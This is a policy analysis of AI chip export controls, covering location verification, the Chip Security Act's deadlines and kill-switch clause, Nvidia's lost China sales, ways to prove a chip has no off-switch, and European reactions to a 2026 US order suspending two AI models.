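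CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. A chipmaker would have a conflict of interest, because it could lose future sales by reporting a large customer.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also located chips without help from the chipmaker or the buyer. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cited a Reuters report from August 2025 that officials had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD.

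Boston Global Forum's *Trump’s Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* noted that officials used the trackers only on selected shipments under investigation. Reuters couldn't establish how many shipments were tracked or which agencies took part, but BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may have been involved.

A hidden tracker can follow a shipment whose buyer would never answer a ping, and it can give prosecutors evidence of the route. But it covers only shipments that officials already suspect, and it is useful only until someone finds it or separates it from the chips. It can't affect how a chip runs, but a buyer who discovered one might find it harder to believe official assurances about what else the shipment contains.

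### How the Chip Security Act changed

The main American proposal to make location checks compulsory is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025. A House version followed a week later. Cotton's bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licence holders would also have had to report any credible sign that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

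By late August 2025, a draft amendment in the U.S. House (2025) extended the deadline to one year. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a new version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act along with two other measures on chip exports to China.

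The table compares the deadlines in Cotton's bill with those in Huizenga's amendment. The last column shows when the amendment's deadlines would fall if it became law at the end of 2026.

| Step | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on which checks it plans to propose | Not required | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | Not required | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
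| Exported chips must have a check | 180 days | One year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of further mechanisms | One year | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Chips must have any further mechanisms that Commerce chooses | Two years after the review | Two years after the review | End of 2030 |

A year is not obviously too long to design a system that has to work in dozens of countries. Avellar's implementation guide for IAPS, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also used about a year as its test of what was achievable soon. But smugglers could move a lot of chips in that time. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

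Cotton's bill required location verification specifically, but the U.S. House amendment would let the department choose from a wider range of "chip security mechanisms":

- **Periodic inspections** or stock counts at the site where the chips should be.
- **Signed statements** that all the chips are accounted for, from American companies that keep the chips under their own secure control, their subsidiaries or other organisations the department considers reliable.
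- **Pings** from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods** that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country.

The requirements could vary by region and by company. For example, an American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Germany, while a new provider in Malaysia might have to answer pings. This would spare low-risk owners some trouble, but it also means the Act wouldn't necessarily put a location check on every exported chip.

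Rehman objected that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so smugglers could have time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports this objection, because the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers when they knew an inspection was coming. The amendment doesn't prevent surprise visits, so the department could require them in its detailed rules.

In another change, which received less attention, the June version requires checks only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. The March version that Rehman quoted would have required them "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, weak checks would be enough to comply if the department recommended them.

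The June amendment leaves out chips in the United States and products not designed or marketed for data centres. That should reassure owners of gaming computers who might have worried about the broader wording of earlier versions. The amendment doesn't require the department to demand location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but it doesn't forbid them. Software checks like those IAPS recommended would be enough to comply.

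Most chips already abroad would also fall outside the requirement, which applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 wouldn't need a location check unless it moved to another country or changed hands, and a smuggler would ignore the requirement.

The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. IAPS thought this would make large-scale cheating much harder, since officials could compare each chip's reply with its registered location. The department could also require companies to report failed checks to BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. That delay is sensible because many lawful chips will stop responding for a while.

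### What the Act would cost

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the version of the bill the House committee approved in March would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each per year.

That money would pay for writing rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. Ten people could run a licensing programme, but they couldn't visit data centres across Asia every week. If the department relied on inspections, someone else would have to pay for most of them.

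CBO also found that the bill's mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level above which federal budget law counts a mandate as expensive. That comparison excludes whatever chipmakers and data centres would spend on location checks. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and new licence conditions don't count as mandates under that law. The comparison covers only the cost of answering the department's questions for companies that help make, sell or move chips but don't need a licence themselves.

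### Where the Act stood in December 2026

Negotiators released the defence bill, the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that it contained new requirements for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) named the Chip Security Act and cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support.

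The Act was close to becoming law, but on 9 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Other parts of the defence bill would restrict chips more directly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These measures and the location checks would support each other, because a ban on direct sales gives smugglers more reason to bring chips into China through third countries.

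### Why the kill-switch clause is not a ban

A clause in the June amendment might seem to settle the question of kill switches for foreign buyers. Under it, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Offline licences aren't named but fit this description, because a chip slows down or stops when its licence expires.

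The clause states only that the Act doesn't order the Secretary to require kill switches. It doesn't prohibit such a requirement, so the Secretary could still impose one if he or she has the power to do so.

The Commerce Department may already have the power to require an off-switch. The same part of the U.S. House amendment preserves the department's other enforcement authority under export law, and BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants. BIS could try to make an off-switch one of those conditions without relying on the Chip Security Act. A chipmaker could then use the clause to argue politically, and perhaps legally, that Congress had not wanted such a requirement, though the argument might not succeed.

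The clause also applies only to government requirements, so it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding an off-switch voluntarily, for example to win permission to sell in a risky market.

The provisions on later, "enhanced" mechanisms also leave open the possibility of an off-switch. Cotton's bill would have made the department study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which plainly included disabling them. It also listed workload verification, or checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. The department would have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate.

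Huizenga's amendment drops both items from the study and says that the department "may" require enhanced mechanisms, where Cotton's bill said "shall". But the study would still cover any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of a chip, and an offline licence is such a method. A future Secretary could argue that the Act permits an off-switch even though it doesn't direct anyone to require one. Opponents could reply that Congress deleted the passage about changing how chips function and specified that the Act doesn't call for kill switches. They could add that the department must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms. The opponents' reading seems more natural, but the amendment doesn't rule out the other one.

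A buyer can most safely assume that the clause makes an American off-switch less likely but not impossible, and even that depends on the wording of the final law. Negotiators changed parts of the package before December, and McGuire said they had softened the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the tracking requirement doesn't mention kill switches.

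The clause's effect therefore depends on whether it appears in the enacted text and which verb it uses. If it said that nothing in the Act *authorises* a kill switch, the department would need another legal basis for requiring one. An outright prohibition would be stronger, provided it also covered the department's older powers. Whether the Act says the department "may" or "shall" require enhanced mechanisms also matters, because "may" would leave the choice to the department.

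Buyers have a technical reason to care about this wording. A location check provides half of what a geofence requires, so a regulator with a working location system would have less left to build. IAPS described "region locking", the strict form of geofencing, as something regulators could add later. A chip that answers pings is still far from having an off-switch if the program that handles them can only read data.

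### Whether chipmakers can do it

Chipmakers have publicly resisted mandatory location checks, partly because they say the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had accepted in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview.

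Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, so his account alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's products make it more believable. In December 2025, three months before its trade association called tracking untested, the company announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. The system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it is hard to argue that a chipmaker can't estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in.

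Catching an uncooperative customer is harder. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool for customers with no reason to cheat, so the trade association's doubts are more reasonable if they concern a system that must work against people trying to defeat it.

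### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, shortly before the defence bill appeared. The announcement came in the week that Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Martin reported that Nvidia also created a team for national security and global intelligence. The company will also have a new head of compliance, who will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

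The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to show lawmakers it could act without a mandate. Its action also gave them evidence that a mandate was practical.

The requirement is stronger than the voluntary version, but Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia will probably use its control over supply to make customers comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The threat of losing supply is serious for a provider that wants next year's chips, but minor for a front company that plans to disappear after one large order.

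The policy also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid the requirement by posing as a university, an ordinary business or a dealer that buys servers for resale. The Chip Security Act would instead apply to the exported chip, whatever kind of customer bought it.

Nvidia's system also differs from the one CSET recommended because Nvidia collects the results itself. The company would have to report customers that it may want to keep, and outsiders might want to see the data because Huang was wrongly confident in 2025 that chips were not being diverted. BIS audits could reduce the problem if officials received the raw measurements as well as Nvidia's conclusions. A certified third party would be more independent, but foreign customers would have to trust another organisation with the locations of their chips.

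Older chips are another weak point. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation for Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a dishonest owner could keep a few Hopper machines in Malaysia to respond to location checks in place of others sent to China.

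## Interpreting China's reaction to suspected off-switches

In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips that outsiders could track and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it, but over the following year it sold almost no AI chips for data centres in China. This is weak evidence that suspicion alone can shut a chipmaker out of a large market, because US restrictions had hit sales before the accusation and the Chinese government had other reasons to keep the chips out.

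### The accusation against the H20

The chip was the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export limits. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H200 but is much weaker. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In July it said it would resume sales, after the government promised to lift the restriction. Late that month the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20.

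According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*, the CAC's grounds were that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The article doesn't name the experts, and their remarks are much weaker evidence than a laboratory test or a photograph of the circuit would have been.

The claim about tracking had some basis. Transformer reported that Petrie had found in Nvidia's documentation that the company's processors already contain the secret key a location check would need. The claim about remote shutdown is harder to support. RAND, CNAS and Petrie had described how a chipmaker could add an off-switch, but their published designs are not evidence that the H20 contained one.

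Nvidia publicly denied the accusation within a week and argued more broadly that kill switches are bad for security. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia still said it would answer any follow-up questions.

Nvidia also linked the accusation to American legislation in that report. It told investors that the Chinese government had raised its questions after lawmakers proposed mandatory features for chips, and that the questions discouraged customers from buying. The timing fits, since the Chip Security Act had reached the Senate in May 2025. Nvidia opposes such bills and has a reason to blame them for lost sales, but it also takes a legal risk if it misleads investors.

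Official discouragement soon went well beyond the H20. Nvidia reported that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products, including any made specially for China, and had encouraged them to buy from Chinese competitors. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

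The United States began granting H20 licences in August 2025. American officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they never published a rule requiring it. Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025) reports only about $50 million in H20 sales under the licences by late October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

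### H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

In January 2026 Washington offered China a much better chip, the H200, when BIS began to consider its export case by case. According to Tang and Tran, total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. Some researchers estimated that this would allow Chinese buyers just under 1 million H200s. Each chip first had to pass through a US testing laboratory, which allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff.

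The United States issued the first licences in February, for small amounts to particular customers. By the end of April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would allow any imports. In May Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

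The Chinese government then relaxed its position slightly. Also in July, The Information reported that officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. For inference (running finished models), officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

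By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

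Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales seems too small to account for the stockpile of 600,000 chips. Such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and at an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. So either most of the stockpile wasn't part of those sales or the reported number of chips is too high.

### What Nvidia lost in China

The table shows Nvidia's sales of Hopper data-centre chips to China in four quarters. The first two figures are for the H20.

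| Quarter ending | Hopper sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | 10.4% |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $57.0 billion | 0.1% |
| April 2026 | None | $81.6 billion | 0% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2.1% |

The total for the last quarter comes from *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Nvidia's Chinese sales fell by about half between April 2025 and October 2026, but their share of its revenue fell further, by four-fifths, because its sales elsewhere grew.

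Nvidia's annual revenue from China fell much more gently. Its *Segment Information* gives $12.3 billion for the financial year to January 2024, $25.0 billion for the next year and $19.7 billion for the year to January 2026. The fall in that last year was only 21%, even though the H20 had almost stopped selling in China by then.

The annual figures measure something different. According to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. A Chinese company's purchase counts as Chinese revenue even if Nvidia ships the goods to another country. The total also includes gaming and workstation cards, which Nvidia could still sell in China. H20 sales made up less than a quarter of the $19.7 billion. The quarterly figures are therefore a better guide to how the dispute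 affected AI chips, and the annual ones aren't comparable with China figures that Nvidia published before it changed its method.

Nvidia wrote that by April 2026 it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market. It blamed both governments, because it couldn't design a competitive product that both would approve. These filings don't give a market share.

Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to whether sales will resume. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) assumed it would earn nothing from data-centre computing chips in China during the quarter to October, but it then sold $2.4 billion worth. Its forecast for the following quarter also excludes China, though this time Kress said shipments had stopped.

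### How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's

Nvidia told investors that its absence had helped competitors gain more customers and software developers. James concluded in August 2026 that Chinese chips had already cornered the home market. The main suppliers include Huawei, which makes the Ascend series, and Cambricon. In 2025, Transformer noted Cambricon's recent momentum and cited reports of plans to triple China's output of AI chips in 2026.

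Chinese factories were still making fewer advanced chips than companies wanted. Tang and Tran wrote that the potential 1 million H200s were more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make in 2026, which puts expected output below 500,000. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong was therefore larger than a year's production of similar Chinese chips.

Quality matters too. Tang and Tran judged that the H200 kept an advantage over Huawei's chips in software, linking many chips together, and performance per watt. The gap narrows when engineers tune a Chinese system closely for a particular task.

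Prices in the unofficial market also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If Chinese chips had been a full substitute, buyers would have had little reason to pay so much. Chinese suppliers have probably replaced Nvidia for a good deal of inference but much less training. Officials have also been more willing to allow imports for training.

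### Four explanations for the lost sales

The accusation about off-switches is one of at least four possible causes. Each predicts a different pattern of sales.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions | Sales recover once Washington grants licences | H20 demand fell after the April 2025 order | H20 orders didn't return, and H200s stopped in Hong Kong |
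| Fear of a switch | China keeps out suspect chips until someone shows they are safe | The summons followed a US bill on chip features | China later admitted some H200s |
| Industrial policy | China allows imports mainly where its own chips fall short | Officials allowed H200s for training | Companies ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards |
| Bargaining with Washington | Access widens or narrows with the talks | The H200 offer came out of US–China negotiations | China held back chips that Washington had agreed to sell |

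US restrictions clearly caused the first fall in H20 sales. Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge more than two months before the CAC's summons, so suspicion of a switch can't explain that loss. But restrictions alone can't explain why sales were about $50 million after licences arrived, down from $4.6 billion in a single earlier quarter.

American conditions may have reduced demand for the H200. The tariff raised its cost, and buyers had to accept limits on resale and disclose who would use the chips remotely. But these conditions don't explain why chips would be shipped to Hong Kong and then held there until China gave permission.

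Nvidia's halt in AI chip sales to China in November 2026 could have had a separate, American cause. Nvidia announced it one day after Washington issued its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) described heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". None of this shows why Nvidia stopped, but the company may have wanted to avoid more trouble in Washington.

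Fear of an off-switch fits the timing of the summons better than it fits later events. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20, so a hidden circuit in one could well be in the other. China nevertheless let some of its largest internet companies buy H200s, even though Nvidia hadn't publicly offered any new proof that the chips were safe.

Officials' preference for Chinese chips in inference is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. A government that feared a switch might well prefer domestic chips for inference, because a shutdown would stop services that people are using, while a company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. But the preference would also suit a government that wanted to reserve the work Chinese chips do best for its own industry.

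The companies themselves don't appear very worried. In October 2026 Reuters reported that three of them, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had placed orders for over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker model that complies with US rules. At list prices the orders were worth over $35 billion, more than Nvidia's China revenue in any of the three years above. The Chinese government could still block delivery, but companies that expected Nvidia's products to stop working would be unlikely to order so many.

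The high price of unofficial H200 servers is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Buyers might be paying less than they would for a server they fully trusted, but the shortage is severe enough to hide any discount. Private companies may also worry less than the government, because a shutdown of every American chip in the country would be a national problem.

**Industrial policy** explains more of the later evidence than any of the other explanations. Tang and Tran cite reports that China sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70:30. Nvidia described a Chinese plan for new data-centre standards, based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth, that officials could use to keep out its chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep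 relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

This explanation also has a weakness. China wanted its own chip industry long before July 2025, yet Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s there in early 2025, so something must have changed. Chinese chips may have become good enough for China to tolerate a restriction, or the American licence order in April may have shown officials how suddenly their supply could stop.

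That second possibility is a security worry even without an off-switch, because a foreign supplier can also withhold deliveries and support. Reuters attributed the import limits to concern about dependence on US technology. A government with that concern would favour Chinese suppliers even if it believed Nvidia's denial.

**Bargaining** is the hardest explanation to test because outsiders don't know what the two governments were asking for. Tang and Tran thought China might use H200 imports as leverage in industrial or diplomatic negotiations, or might need time to coordinate its own agencies. If China had wanted the H200, it should have taken the chips when Washington offered them. It might have been holding out for something else, such as the better Blackwell chips, but almost any decision would fit that explanation. A series of import approvals that closely followed progress in the talks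 would be stronger evidence of bargaining.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. American restrictions started the decline, and Chinese import policy prevented a recovery. The accusation gave Chinese officials a security argument for a policy they probably wanted anyway. It may also have deterred some cautious buyers, particularly in government, but no published figure separates their lost orders from Nvidia's other lost sales. A better test would compare Nvidia with another American chipmaker that faced the same licences but no accusation.

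A chip seller therefore can't use the drop from $4.6 billion to $50 million to measure what a suspected switch costs. But the accusation showed how easily a government can raise the suspicion. The CAC didn't have to demonstrate a switch, and Nvidia's specific denial didn't settle the matter. Any government that already wants to favour local suppliers could use the same argument.

### How a seller could prove there is no switch

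A seller can't prove that a switch is absent just by running the chip. Suppose a hidden circuit stops the chip when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. A buyer who finds no switch has therefore shown only that the tests didn't trigger one.

A convincing case would have to cover the firmware, the circuits and the chips' route to the buyer. Most of these checks are possible in principle, but some would be expensive or uncomfortable for a chipmaker.

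The firmware is the easiest part to check. Nvidia could let an independent laboratory read the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the result matches what the chips run. This would establish only what the firmware does on the day of the test, and Nvidia could sign a different version later, so the laboratory would have to examine every update. Buyers would be safer if the chip also required their own signature before accepting new firmware, because Nvidia couldn't then change it without their approval.

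To check the circuits, a laboratory would choose chips at random, strip them layer by layer and compare photographs of each layer with the design files. If every chip contained the same hidden circuit, a few samples could in principle reveal it. A chipmaker that hid a switch in only one chip in 1,000 would be much harder to catch. The laboratory would have to destroy about 2,300 chips for a 90% chance of including an altered one, which would cost around $69 million if each chip is worth $30,000. A switch this rare would leave most chips running but could still interrupt large training runs.

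The design files are a bigger obstacle than the cost. They are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and a Chinese laboratory that received them could pass them to Nvidia's competitors. US export restrictions also cover some technology for developing and making advanced chips, so Nvidia might need a licence to hand the files over. Using a laboratory in a third country would be more realistic, if Chinese officials accepted its findings.

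A buyer can test some of the chips without the seller's help by disconnecting them from every network and keeping them working. If they run for a year, they don't depend on monthly licences or regular contact with the manufacturer. The test is inexpensive, but it can't rule out a counter that stops the chip after 18 months, or a remote stop command, which a disconnected chip couldn't receive.

The H200's licence terms require every chip to pass through a laboratory in the United States before it goes to China, and a suspicious buyer could see this inspection as an opportunity to tamper with the chip. Nvidia could ask for permission to let the buyer's representatives watch the inspection and seal the packages afterwards. An independent laboratory could also compare some of the inspected chips with uninspected ones of the same model.

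Sellers should also be careful about what they deny. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run software that can indicate which country a chip is in, so a broad denial that anyone can track its products would no longer be believable. A narrower statement, that nobody except the operator can stop or slow the chip, is easier to defend and more directly addresses what buyers fear.

Even a perfect laboratory test would apply only to the chips and firmware examined. Nvidia has warned investors that the US government may one day require mechanisms that track chips and disable or impair them after unauthorised use. A buyer planning several years of purchases would want new tests for each chip generation and a promise of notice if the law changed.

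Testing is worth paying for only if the result would affect the buyer's decision. Before testing starts, a seller can ask the buyer which result would lead to an order. A buyer who is really worried about a switch should be able to name a laboratory and a standard of proof. About seven weeks after the summons, China's regulators raised a different complaint, which no inspection of the H20 could have resolved. On 15 September 2025, the antitrust authorities announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them the weaker chips that US rules required.

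## Buying chips that a foreign government might disable

Most countries in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia have no large AI chipmaker, so they can't respond to the fear of an off-switch as China did, by keeping American chips out and favouring local suppliers. But they talked more about kill switches in 2026, after a shutdown of AI software that didn't involve exported chips. The evidence so far shows that their statements have changed more than their purchases.

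### The June shutoff of two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

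The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the company announced that the government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

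Customers reach these models over the internet, so Anthropic could cut them off without an off-switch in any chip. No customer's hardware stopped working, and a European company with its own Nvidia servers could have kept running any model stored on them.

The episode is still relevant to chip buyers because it shows how the US government can use export law. The order took effect within hours and affected existing customers as well as new ones. American customers also lost access, although the order wasn't aimed at them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

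If exported chips needed licences, the exporting government could use a similar letter to order the issuer to stop renewing licences for a whole country. With staggered 30-day licences renewed ten days early, each chip would have 10 to 40 days left when renewals stopped, so an 18-day refusal would disable about 27% of the chips.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, written for the think tank CEPA, called European fears overblown. He saw the shutoff as a hasty response to the alleged jailbreak, made with the only legal tool the administration had. He argued that a government trying to coerce its allies could do so in ways that hurt its own most profitable companies less. This is a reasonable account of the motive, but the motive doesn't change how much money a company loses when it goes without a service for 18 days.

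### The State Department's cable

On 16 July Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent diplomats around the world a cable with arguments against talk of a kill switch. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, he didn't name Anthropic or mention the June order directly, but argued that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology, or testing a powerful model for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch. The testing period came from an executive order of 2 June, in which the president asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily.

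The cable added that "there is no government 'magic button'". That accurately describes June, when the government sent a letter and Anthropic switched the models off. But "narrow" is a poor description of an order that led to the suspension of two models for everyone. Buyers also have little reason to care whether an official or a company switches off what they bought.

The cable told diplomats to promote American AI infrastructure with the line "They build it. It's yours." This argument is stronger for chips than for models, because the buyer has the chip on site and can keep using it if the seller stops cooperating. An offline licence would weaken the argument, since the buyer would own a chip that needed someone else's permission to run.

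Two members of the European Parliament were not persuaded. Christophe Grudler told Reuters that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla pointed to American threats against countries such as Denmark. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the June order but thought Washington's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends made it hard to convince them of the cable's message.

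In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington hoping above all for a promise of future access to advanced chips and models. According to Reiners, he came home without even an informal one.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, made the American case against self-sufficiency in an essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He argued that countries that each build their own AI systems will spend billions copying products that are already out of date. He pointed out that the United States had no national champion in 5G equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the software that runs over the networks.

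The comparison offers limited reassurance because American networks could choose between Ericsson and Nokia, suppliers in different countries, while buyers of the best AI chips depend mainly on American companies. The essay contains no guarantee of access and doesn't explain what an ally could do if Washington withdrew it.

### What European companies and governments have done

The most quoted evidence of European fear is a survey of 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany. Almost three-quarters feared an American "kill switch" on technology as much as a ransomware attack, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*. More than half thought they would survive no more than a day without American cloud and digital services, and fewer than half had a documented and tested plan for carrying on.

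Proton, which produced the survey, sells a product for keeping businesses running through such a shutdown. It also sells email and file storage, the services for which the companies had most often sought European alternatives. The survey covered online services in general, so it did not measure how many companies would refuse an AI chip. Some 68% said they would move to a European provider if someone used the kill switch, which is a much weaker commitment than moving now.

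Governments have gone further, though the June shutoff can't explain all of it. On 3 June, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Union announced a plan to strengthen its own chip, cloud and AI industries (ABC News, *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI*, 2026). Earlier that year, the Atlantic Council (2026) found that most EU governments were reluctant to discriminate against American suppliers because they lacked local alternatives.

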